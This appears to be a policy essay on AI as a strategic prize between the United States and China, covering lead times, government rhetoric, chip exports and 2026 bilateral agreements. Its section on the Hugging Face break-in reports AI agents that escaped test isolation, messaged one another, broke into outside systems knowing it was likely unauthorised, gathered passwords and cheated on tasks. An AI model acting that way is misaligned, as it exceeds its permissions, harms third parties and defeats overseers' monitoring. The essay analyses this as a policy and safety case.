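For *AI and International Security* (2026), Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed eighteen people, including former defence officials and heads of American nuclear laboratories. Many thought that adoption would determine how much armed forces gained from AI, a view close to Ding's. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared the problem of adoption to sitting down to a feast when "your jaw is wired shut".

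Pruet and colleagues write that AI has not yet changed the foundations of any nation's power. They suggest that either the models are not capable enough or people have not learned how to use them, much as factory owners at first used electricity only to replace a central engine. The larger military benefits they describe are still possibilities. Nuclear-armed submarines, for example, deter an attack because they are hard to find. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times as fast from 2030, the field would make a century of progress at the old pace by 2040, and new submarines might no longer be able to hide.

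All four authors work for OpenAI, which sells AI to governments. Everyone interviewed for the paper worked for an American institution, and one was OpenAI's own chief economist. Three weeks after the paper was published, OpenAI announced an agreement to deploy its technology on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to BISI's *OpenAI-DoW Deal*. In July it made the general case for such work in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). OpenAI gains if officials believe AI will reshape the balance of power, so its researchers' admission that this has not happened yet deserves more weight than their predictions.

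### How long a lead lasts

The usual way to measure a lead is to take a follower's newest model and find how long ago the leader first had one as good. Many comparisons use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so their lag is also a rough guide to how long an American advantage lasts.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported in May 2026 that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January on an index that combines many tests. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the lag in cyber skill at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. A later estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* was at the upper end of that range. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, evaluated one model from the Chinese company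 DeepSeek.

| Source | Comparison | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months on average since 2023, varying from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the best American models, general ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber skill | 4 to 7 months |
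| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber skill | 6 to 7 months |

Measuring the gap between leading AI developers and their followers in months is less exact than it looks. Epoch AI's four-month gap corresponds to eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Developers can also train their models for well-known public tests, which may make followers look closer to the leaders than they are.

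Some observers think the American lead has disappeared. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford's *AI Index* as finding that the gap in performance has "effectively closed". In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in one ranking of web programming, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated it as a turning point. But The Decoder reports that AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together and found it far behind the best American models at attacking software. CAISI attaches wide uncertainty to that comparison because it used a single benchmark with 41 tasks. By late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) was warning that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

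For ordinary commercial work, a lead in AI may matter less than price. Bloomberg Businessweek gave seven American and Chinese models the same instructions for building a fictional coffee shop's website, and most produced a fully working site. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that the job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $4.08 with a model from Alibaba. One small task is weak evidence about harder work, but Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash are among the American firms that have adopted Chinese models.

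The lag also depends on what the leaders let others see. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if their developers could not follow the Americans closely. Chinese developers learn from published research and proven techniques as well as from distillation. A government could therefore use secrecy to make the prize more exclusive, though probably never completely.

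Computing power is harder to copy than a model. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, which argues for slowing down, estimates that the United States has about sixteen times as much computing power as China. A country that downloads an excellent model still needs chips to run millions of copies, so it might have a model as good as its rival's best but get much less work out of it.

### What a few months could be worth

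A short lead could still be decisive if AI speeds up AI research. Without that speedup, if two countries do research at the same normal pace and one is six months ahead, its lead stays at half a year's worth of research.

Now suppose that AI systems let a country do ten years' worth of research in a year. If the leader gets them six months before the follower, it can do five years' worth of research in that time. The follower is still six months behind on the calendar, but the gap between their technologies has grown from six months' worth of research at the old pace to five years' worth. The gap will keep growing if research continues to speed up. It will shrink if the follower can copy the leader's results, or if research has to wait for new chips and laboratory experiments.

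A six-month lag could therefore mean either a modest prize or an overwhelming one, and better tests of current models cannot settle which. Pruet and colleagues link gradual improvement to the idea of AI as a normal technology, and abrupt improvement to the fear that a small lead will be decisive. They add a middle case, "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary ability in a few areas such as cyber operations. An abrupt military advantage also would not require AI that improves itself. If one side's system can plan a few moves further ahead than its opponent's, it can set traps that the opponent cannot detect.

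### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents (models that do long tasks by themselves) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, in an environment meant to be isolated and with some of the usual safeguards turned off. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model.

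The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on those 198 caused most of the trouble. They found ways to leave one another messages and to reach the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. They then broke into other companies' systems to search for answers, which did not improve their scores. Most of the agents had already cheated their way to the right answer, but they wrongly concluded from a public description of the test that the answer alone would not be enough.

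Some of the agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised. One agent paused over this, and another then posted a go-ahead signal with a six-minute deadline. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the attack the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

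An intelligence service would pay well for the cyber skills OpenAI was testing. Hugging Face needed such skills too, and used a Chinese open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself against an attack. Its chief executive thinks the systems that stopped the attack can stop many more. A critic in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* calls that overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

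The incident partly supports the first step of the prize argument, that the hazard and the benefit come from the same thing. The useful and harmful behavior draw on the same skill, but no customer wants an agent that attacks the wrong company, so better training might in principle keep the skill and remove the overstepping. In practice the two may be hard to separate, because customers pay for persistence and OpenAI found that its training had rewarded some of the cheating. The hazard could be worse for a state than for a company. If an agent on a spying mission strayed into a nuclear power's military network, that government might mistake the intrusion for the start of an attack.

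The incident is much weaker evidence that AI could cause human extinction. The agents were trying to get a test result, and a Hugging Face engineer told Fortune (2026) that the one he had studied "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI has published no evidence that the agents meant to hurt anyone, and it was able to stop the tests and lock away the model. Killing everyone would also take far more than entering a company's servers.

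Other parts of the episode are less reassuring. OpenAI rebuilt the affected system in early July, but within days the agents had found another way onto the internet. Some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and gaining access that might help the group. People who worry about loss of control have long predicted that AI systems would seek resources like these whatever their final goals were.

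OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It has a commercial reason to present its models as powerful, though it hardly gains from admitting that it missed the signs. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an outside analysis, but according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the weeks when the behaviour developed.

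### How far experts disagree

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear both that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". The claim about arithmetic is out of date, but people who know the technology well still disagree about whether AI will end the human race.

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some of them how likely it was that people's inability to control future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and the median answer was 10%. The median was only 5% when the question asked about AI in general, even though that includes loss of control along with other causes. The answers depend too much on wording to be precise estimates.

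A 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute produced lower figures. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among specialists and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Individual estimates vary much more widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky has put the chance of catastrophe above 95%, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has put it below 0.01%.

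All these figures predate the Hugging Face incident, which both sides can cite. Those who fear loss of control can point out that the agents got round their isolation and organised themselves without instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach suggests that a company ran a dangerous test with weak safeguards and overlooked the alarms, and that other industries have learned to correct such failings. The second reading is plausible for July's agents, but it assumes that developers will keep up their precautions, even though a race gives them a reason not to. It also assumes that monitoring will still work on systems that are better at hiding what they do.

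The size of the danger is therefore much less certain than its existence. Governments could take the danger seriously and still race, since both states in the worked example build when the risk is 10%.

### Which properties of a prize AI has

Of the four properties that make a prize hard to give up, AI most clearly has early benefit. Companies earn large revenues from it and governments can already use its cyber capabilities, whereas the worst harms that researchers fear have not occurred. But if Ding is right, most of the economic benefit will take years to spread, so a state that held back now would mainly be giving up benefits it expects but does not yet have.

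How much a country benefits from AI depends only partly on being ahead of its rivals. Skill at attacking networks is most valuable when the other side's defences cannot match it, so one country's gain is largely another's loss. Commercial AI spreads more freely between countries, and American firms are already saving money by using Chinese models.

AI is harder to monopolize than people imply when they talk about winning a race. A leader can expect to keep a new capability to itself for between four months and a year. The American advantage in computing power is more durable. For one country to gain the exclusive control it would need to dominate the rest, AI would have to greatly accelerate its own development, and the leader would have to stop others from copying the results.

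Whether a less advanced AI model can replace the best one depends on the use. Polsia, a start-up in San Francisco, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model, although its founder told Businessweek that he would use Anthropic's if cost were no problem. For much commercial work, a model some way behind the best is good enough, and a country that stopped at today's level would keep most of that benefit. In cyber operations, a model six months out of date may be no substitute, because the other side could use a newer one to find weaknesses that the older one had missed. By limiting the most advanced systems, governments would therefore give up little in ordinary business but much more in military and intelligence work.

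## How governments described AI and what they did in 2025 and 2026

Governments rarely publish their private views on how valuable or dangerous AI is. Their official texts and policies are the best evidence of whether they worry more about the technology or about a rival's lead in it. The texts are weaker evidence than the policies because officials choose their words for an audience, but they show which arguments officials expect that audience to accept.

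### Labels and word counts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells labelled passages in their twenty-five American texts with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "militarization". They took the first codes from securitization theory and added more after an initial reading. The texts included government documents, statements by scientists and other experts, and articles from CNN and The New York Times.

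The national security commission's report was far more military in tone than Biden's 2023 order. A 2020 Congressional Research Service report, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, was even more so. Militarization made up 43.7% of its labels, though that mostly reflects the report's subject.

Across all the texts, the label "regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "adversary" once. "Militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times and never with "catastrophic". This pattern would appear if people who think of AI as a source of power lose sight of the common danger, but also if defence officials wrote about weapons and scientists wrote about catastrophe, without either group influencing the other.

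It is unclear which of the commission's reports the study covers. The reference list names the interim report of November 2019, but 696 mentions of China would be a lot for that fairly short document. They would fit more easily in the final report of March 2021, which has more than 700 pages. The date matters because Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells consider whether threat-based language came from the first Trump administration, and the final report appeared after Biden took office. They call their evidence inconclusive, partly because an order Trump signed in December 2020 has much of the calmer tone they associate with Biden. They also do not report whether a second reader would have applied the labels the same way.

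*Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner's case for winning the race, also uses "national security" more often than "humanity", 31 times to six. Of its seven uses of "existential", three refer to an "existential race" with China and only one clearly refers to the danger that AI poses to humanity. But Aschenbrenner spends a long chapter on how people might control superintelligence, so he takes the danger more seriously than these counts suggest.

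None of this evidence shows that describing AI as a national contest makes people less willing to accept restraint. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read either that description or a different one, then ask which policies they support.

### What companies told the American government

In early 2025 the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI action plan, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes the leading companies' responses. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that a patchwork of state rules could undermine American leadership. Google described a "global AI competition" and asked for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic supported the aim of strengthening American dominance and asked the government to remove barriers to the rapid use of AI.

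The companies were writing to an administration that had already announced its goal to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", a phrase Google quoted with approval. Their submissions are therefore better evidence of what they thought would persuade officials than of what they believed. The companies used the language of rivalry to argue against regulation, but Anthropic also used it to support a safety measure, arguing that federal agencies should be able to test any powerful AI system quickly.

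Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made both arguments to Congress in 2023. He warned of "extraordinarily grave threats" to national security from AI within two to three years, and also said that an American pause would give adversaries the technology's power. The second argument depends on fear of a rival, which is the fourth step of the prize argument.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must drop its safety rules to win the AI race, and describes it as a dominant idea in both Washington and Beijing. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. Trump renewed the effort in December by ordering the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in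 court.

### How Chinese officials describe AI

Chinese leaders tend to describe AI as both a prize and a danger in the same speech. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping called AI a strategic technology and told officials to master advanced chips and basic software. He also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". At a 2018 session, he had urged China to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies.

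At the UN Security Council in 2023, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing other countries' progress. He also warned that AI could change the nature of war and urged states not to use it to seek military dominance. His warning about a common danger and his complaint about a rival supported each other, because a limit on military AI would apply to the country he was accusing.

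*Mutually Assured Deregulation* treats China's 2023 rules on generative AI as a version of the Regulation Sacrifice. The final rules dropped a draft requirement for every provider to obtain a licence in advance, and one scholar thinks that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage. But the rules still required security assessments and content in keeping with "core socialist values". Beijing was evidently willing to slow its companies down to protect the Party's control over information. A government can thus value AI as a prize and still restrict it to protect something it considers important enough.

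There is less evidence about China's motives than about America's. The Chinese government doesn't hold open hearings or publish companies' comments on draft rules, so outsiders have to infer its reasons from official statements and changes between drafts.

### When national measures protect everyone

Describing AI in national terms does not always lead to policies that harm other countries. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells build on Buzan and Wæver's distinction between positive and negative links. A link is positive when governments agree on what threatens them, so that steps one takes for its own safety also help the others, and negative when they see one another as the threat.

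Limits on what models can do in biology are a positive link, as is a rule that companies selling DNA must check orders for dangerous sequences. Governments have a selfish reason to agree on such measures, because every state wants to keep its monopoly on organised force and so dislikes technology that lets small groups challenge it. Giving existing ministries new instructions is also easier than negotiating a treaty.

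It is less clear that securing model weights makes everyone safer. Protecting American weights from Chinese spies also keeps them from criminals, which helps China, but it lengthens the American lead, which China may see as a greater threat than the criminals. The overall effect depends partly on how Washington uses the lead and how Beijing reacts.

*Winning the Race*, the AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025, would require institutions that receive federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. It also calls for the government to help companies protect their AI from spies and disloyal staff. Yet it encourages companies to release open-weight models, in the hope that American ones will become the world's standard. Anyone can download those models, so the security measures protect only the models that companies keep private.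 That protection does not last long, because open models trail the best closed ones by months.

These examples show that a government can reduce a common danger for national reasons. They do not refute the prize argument, because screening DNA orders weakens the United States' position very little and protecting model weights strengthens it. The harder cases are those where a state must give up some of its advantage to reduce the danger.

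### What the prize argument predicts

If the prize argument is right, rival governments should be able to cooperate against accidents and against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. They would be unlikely to accept limits that would make them give up their position, such as a cap on how capable their best models may become. Each may also try to impose limits on the other.

It would count against the argument if a government gave up an important advantage without getting anything similar from its rival. It would also count against it if a government refused to cooperate when it had nothing to lose by cooperating, since the prize could not explain the refusal. Cases that don't fit the argument are more useful than cases that do, because it is easy to make a prediction fit events that have already happened.

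### American policy at home

Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI within hours of taking office in January 2025. The order had required developers of the largest models to tell the government how they trained and tested them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare this duty with normal practice in aviation and medicine. The White House called the order's requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership.

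The July 2025 plan describes a race for global dominance in AI and would remove rules that slow companies down. It also has government experts test the most advanced models for national security risks, and it supports research on understanding and controlling AI systems. Neither of these safety measures requires a company to stop building anything. The plan fits the prediction well, though a government that simply disliked regulation could have written most of it.

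State governments have gone somewhat further. California passed a law in September 2025 requiring large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. California is home to many of the companies that benefit most from AI, and it acted without waiting for China to do the same. But the duties are light and do not limit what a company may build.

By September 2026, prominent people in technology and politics were calling for stricter AI regulation (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also ruled out slowing AI down (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

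On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It could make accidents less likely without the United States losing its lead, so it fits the prediction. Auditors could still matter if they reported a danger serious enough to persuade a company to stop, but the decision would be the company's.

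Two months later Trump told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not if they would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, also quotes him telling reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. Trump was openly weighing the danger against a prize he described as both wealth and victory.

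### Selling chips to a rival

American controls on chip exports fit the prize argument because they are meant to slow China down without restraining the United States. But the government has applied them in ways that are harder to reconcile with that argument. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, from selling its H20 chip to China, then let sales resume in July. In December Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

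A government that thought AI would decide which country dominated the world should not sell its rival the means to catch up. Officials who supported the sales argued that selling to China would keep it dependent on American technology and pay for American research. That may have been their real reason, but Nvidia also stood to earn billions and had lobbied hard for permission. For at least part of this period, the desire to make money from AI was stronger than the desire to stay ahead of China.

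China did not act as if it were in a simple race either. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary, as saying that Chinese companies have ordered few H200 chips while China develops its own. He thinks China is many years behind. If he is right, China has accepted a slower start, giving up computing power it could use now so that it will depend less on the United States later.

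The United States tightened its chip export controls again on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Chinese companies had been renting advanced American chips in data centres outside China. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* explains that exporters now need a licence to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump has nevertheless suggested that Nvidia might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. That would preserve a lead of a few years while earning money from older chips, which fits the prize argument better than the earlier sales did.

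### Proposals for the whole world

In February 2025 about sixty countries, including China, signed a general statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. The United States and Britain refused, although the statement was nonbinding. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". The US refusal is evidence that the prize argument is incomplete, because signing would have done the country no measurable harm. The administration's dislike of international rules explains the refusal better.

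China has been more willing to propose such rules. In July 2025, three days after the American plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang suggested creating a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hoped to host in Shanghai. An accompanying action plan called for shared safety standards, open-source technology and help for poorer countries. After the September 2026 summit, a foreign ministry spokesman repeated that the UN should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

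China would give up little under these proposals. Openness helps the country that is behind, a new organisation in Shanghai would add to China's influence, and the plan sets no limit on anyone's capabilities. If both countries see AI as a strategic prize, the one in second place is likely to favour sharing and the leader to resist it. Chinese officials may well be sincere about safety too, since the same proposals could serve both aims. A Chinese offer to limit its own best models in exchange for American limits would be much stronger evidence of that sincerity.

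The Chinese government has been speeding up the use of AI at home. In August 2025 the State Council set a goal for adoption of AI devices and agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan matches Ding's view that the main economic gain from a technology comes from its wide use. If Chinese leaders agree with him, they might lose less than the Americans from a pause in frontier research, as long as the pause did not affect models already in use.

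### The incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the American government announced that the United States and China would hold talks on AI and set up a channel to warn each other of serious incidents. Beijing confirmed this the next day in nearly identical words, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* shows. Both texts describe talks about "risks and benefits". The White House said that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text still used the term AI.

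Bessent said that the talks might cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological capabilities to non-state groups. On 10 November he added that the two sides expected to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. If the prize argument is right, governments should agree on these subjects, because a government that learns of a runaway agent in time can stop it without giving its rival the advantage that capping its best model would.

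Recent events gave the United States and China a reason to talk. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Australia said an OpenAI agent had entered a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a similar intrusion into American or Chinese systems would be a likely reason to send a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to focus on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

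A channel between governments is useful only once somebody knows what has happened. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack four days after Hugging Face announced it, so an American official with a direct line to Beijing would have had nothing to report before then. Triolo says both countries would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other.

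A warning can also give away secrets. If Washington told Beijing that an American AI agent had escaped, it might have to reveal what the agent could do and how it got out. Each side would therefore be tempted to report late or say little, especially about its newest models. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if the two governments can protect sensitive information. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that by mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

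Chris McGuire, a former American security official, said the September summit may have produced close to the most the US-China relationship can bear. He thinks the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That resembles the models of a close race, in which neither side can comfortably slow down. The United States and the Soviet Union also set up a hotline in 1963, and both went on building nuclear weapons.

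### Human control of military decisions

On 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Xi himself said more generally that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

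The agreement's effect depends on which actions count as major and how much a person must do to be "involved". An officer might choose each target, or might approve a whole operation that machines then carry out by themselves. A strict rule could put a state at a disadvantage in a war, because a force that waits for a human may react more slowly than one that does not. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance.

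Other American policy suggests a loose reading. In September the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. At the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which ended the day after Bessent's interview, the United States opposed a stronger text. Two Senate bills meant to preserve human judgment in the armed forces have not passed.

The agreement would fit the prize argument if it covers only decisions, such as starting a nuclear war, that neither government wants to leave to a machine. It would count against the argument if the two sides came to apply it to ordinary combat and found a way to verify compliance. In one interview, Bessent treated AI as a danger the two countries share, but also treated China's AI as a reason for the United States to go faster. He said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that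 the United States must stay ahead in AI. He also called Chinese models dangerous and described American frontier labs as the best defence against them.

Both governments had promised that the new dialogue would hold its own session in November, but it is unclear whether it did. Neither Trump's opening remarks to Xi nor China's account of the meeting mentioned AI chips. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

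### Other explanations for the same policies

Most of what the two governments did fits the prize argument, but other explanations also account for much of it. The table shows what three of them would predict about American policy. The entries are rough judgments.

| What the American government did | A prize it wants to keep | Company lobbying | Doubt about the worst dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set no national limit on the most capable models | Expected | Expected | Expected |
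| Refused to slow down when leading executives urged caution | Expected | Not expected from those companies | Expected |
| Sold H200 chips to China | Not expected | Expected | No clear prediction |
| Refused to sign the Paris statement | Not expected | Possible | Possible |
| Agreed to an incident channel with China | Expected | No clear prediction | Expected, if officials take lesser accidents seriously |

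Lobbying explains the chip sales better than the strategic prize does, and the companies' 2025 submissions show what they wanted from the government. It does not explain as well why the president refused to slow down in September 2026, when some of the most important executives were urging caution. But companies disagree with one another. A chip maker that profits from every new data centre has little reason to want a slower pace, and an executive who calls for caution may mean that everyone should slow down together.

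Doubt about the danger is harder to separate from desire for the prize. An official who thought runaway agents were a real risk but human extinction was not would support a warning channel and oppose a slowdown, as the prize argument predicts. That position would rest on a judgment about probability, which better evidence of danger might change. If the prize were the main obstacle, better evidence might have little effect, since in the worked example both states build even when they fully accept the risk. Officials usually defend their policies by citing leadership and economic value, which suggests that the prize matters to them, but a politician who thought the danger was imaginary would say much the same.

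Some of the cooperation may be ordinary diplomacy, since presidents who meet several times in a year want something to announce after each meeting. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the consultant George Chen suggests that both sides may prefer to start with easier subjects, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. An incident channel with no staff or rules is also easy to announce. If such motives shaped the agreements of 2026, the agreements are weaker evidence of how either government views the danger than their wording implies.

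The difficulty of checking a limit would also produce the pattern that the prize argument predicts. Two governments that feared AI more than each other might still refuse to cap their best models if neither could tell whether the other was complying. A warning channel is easier to agree on because it needs no inspectors and either side can stop using it at any time. The events of 2025 and 2026 do not rule out this explanation, because neither government has yet offered the other a limit that inspectors could check.
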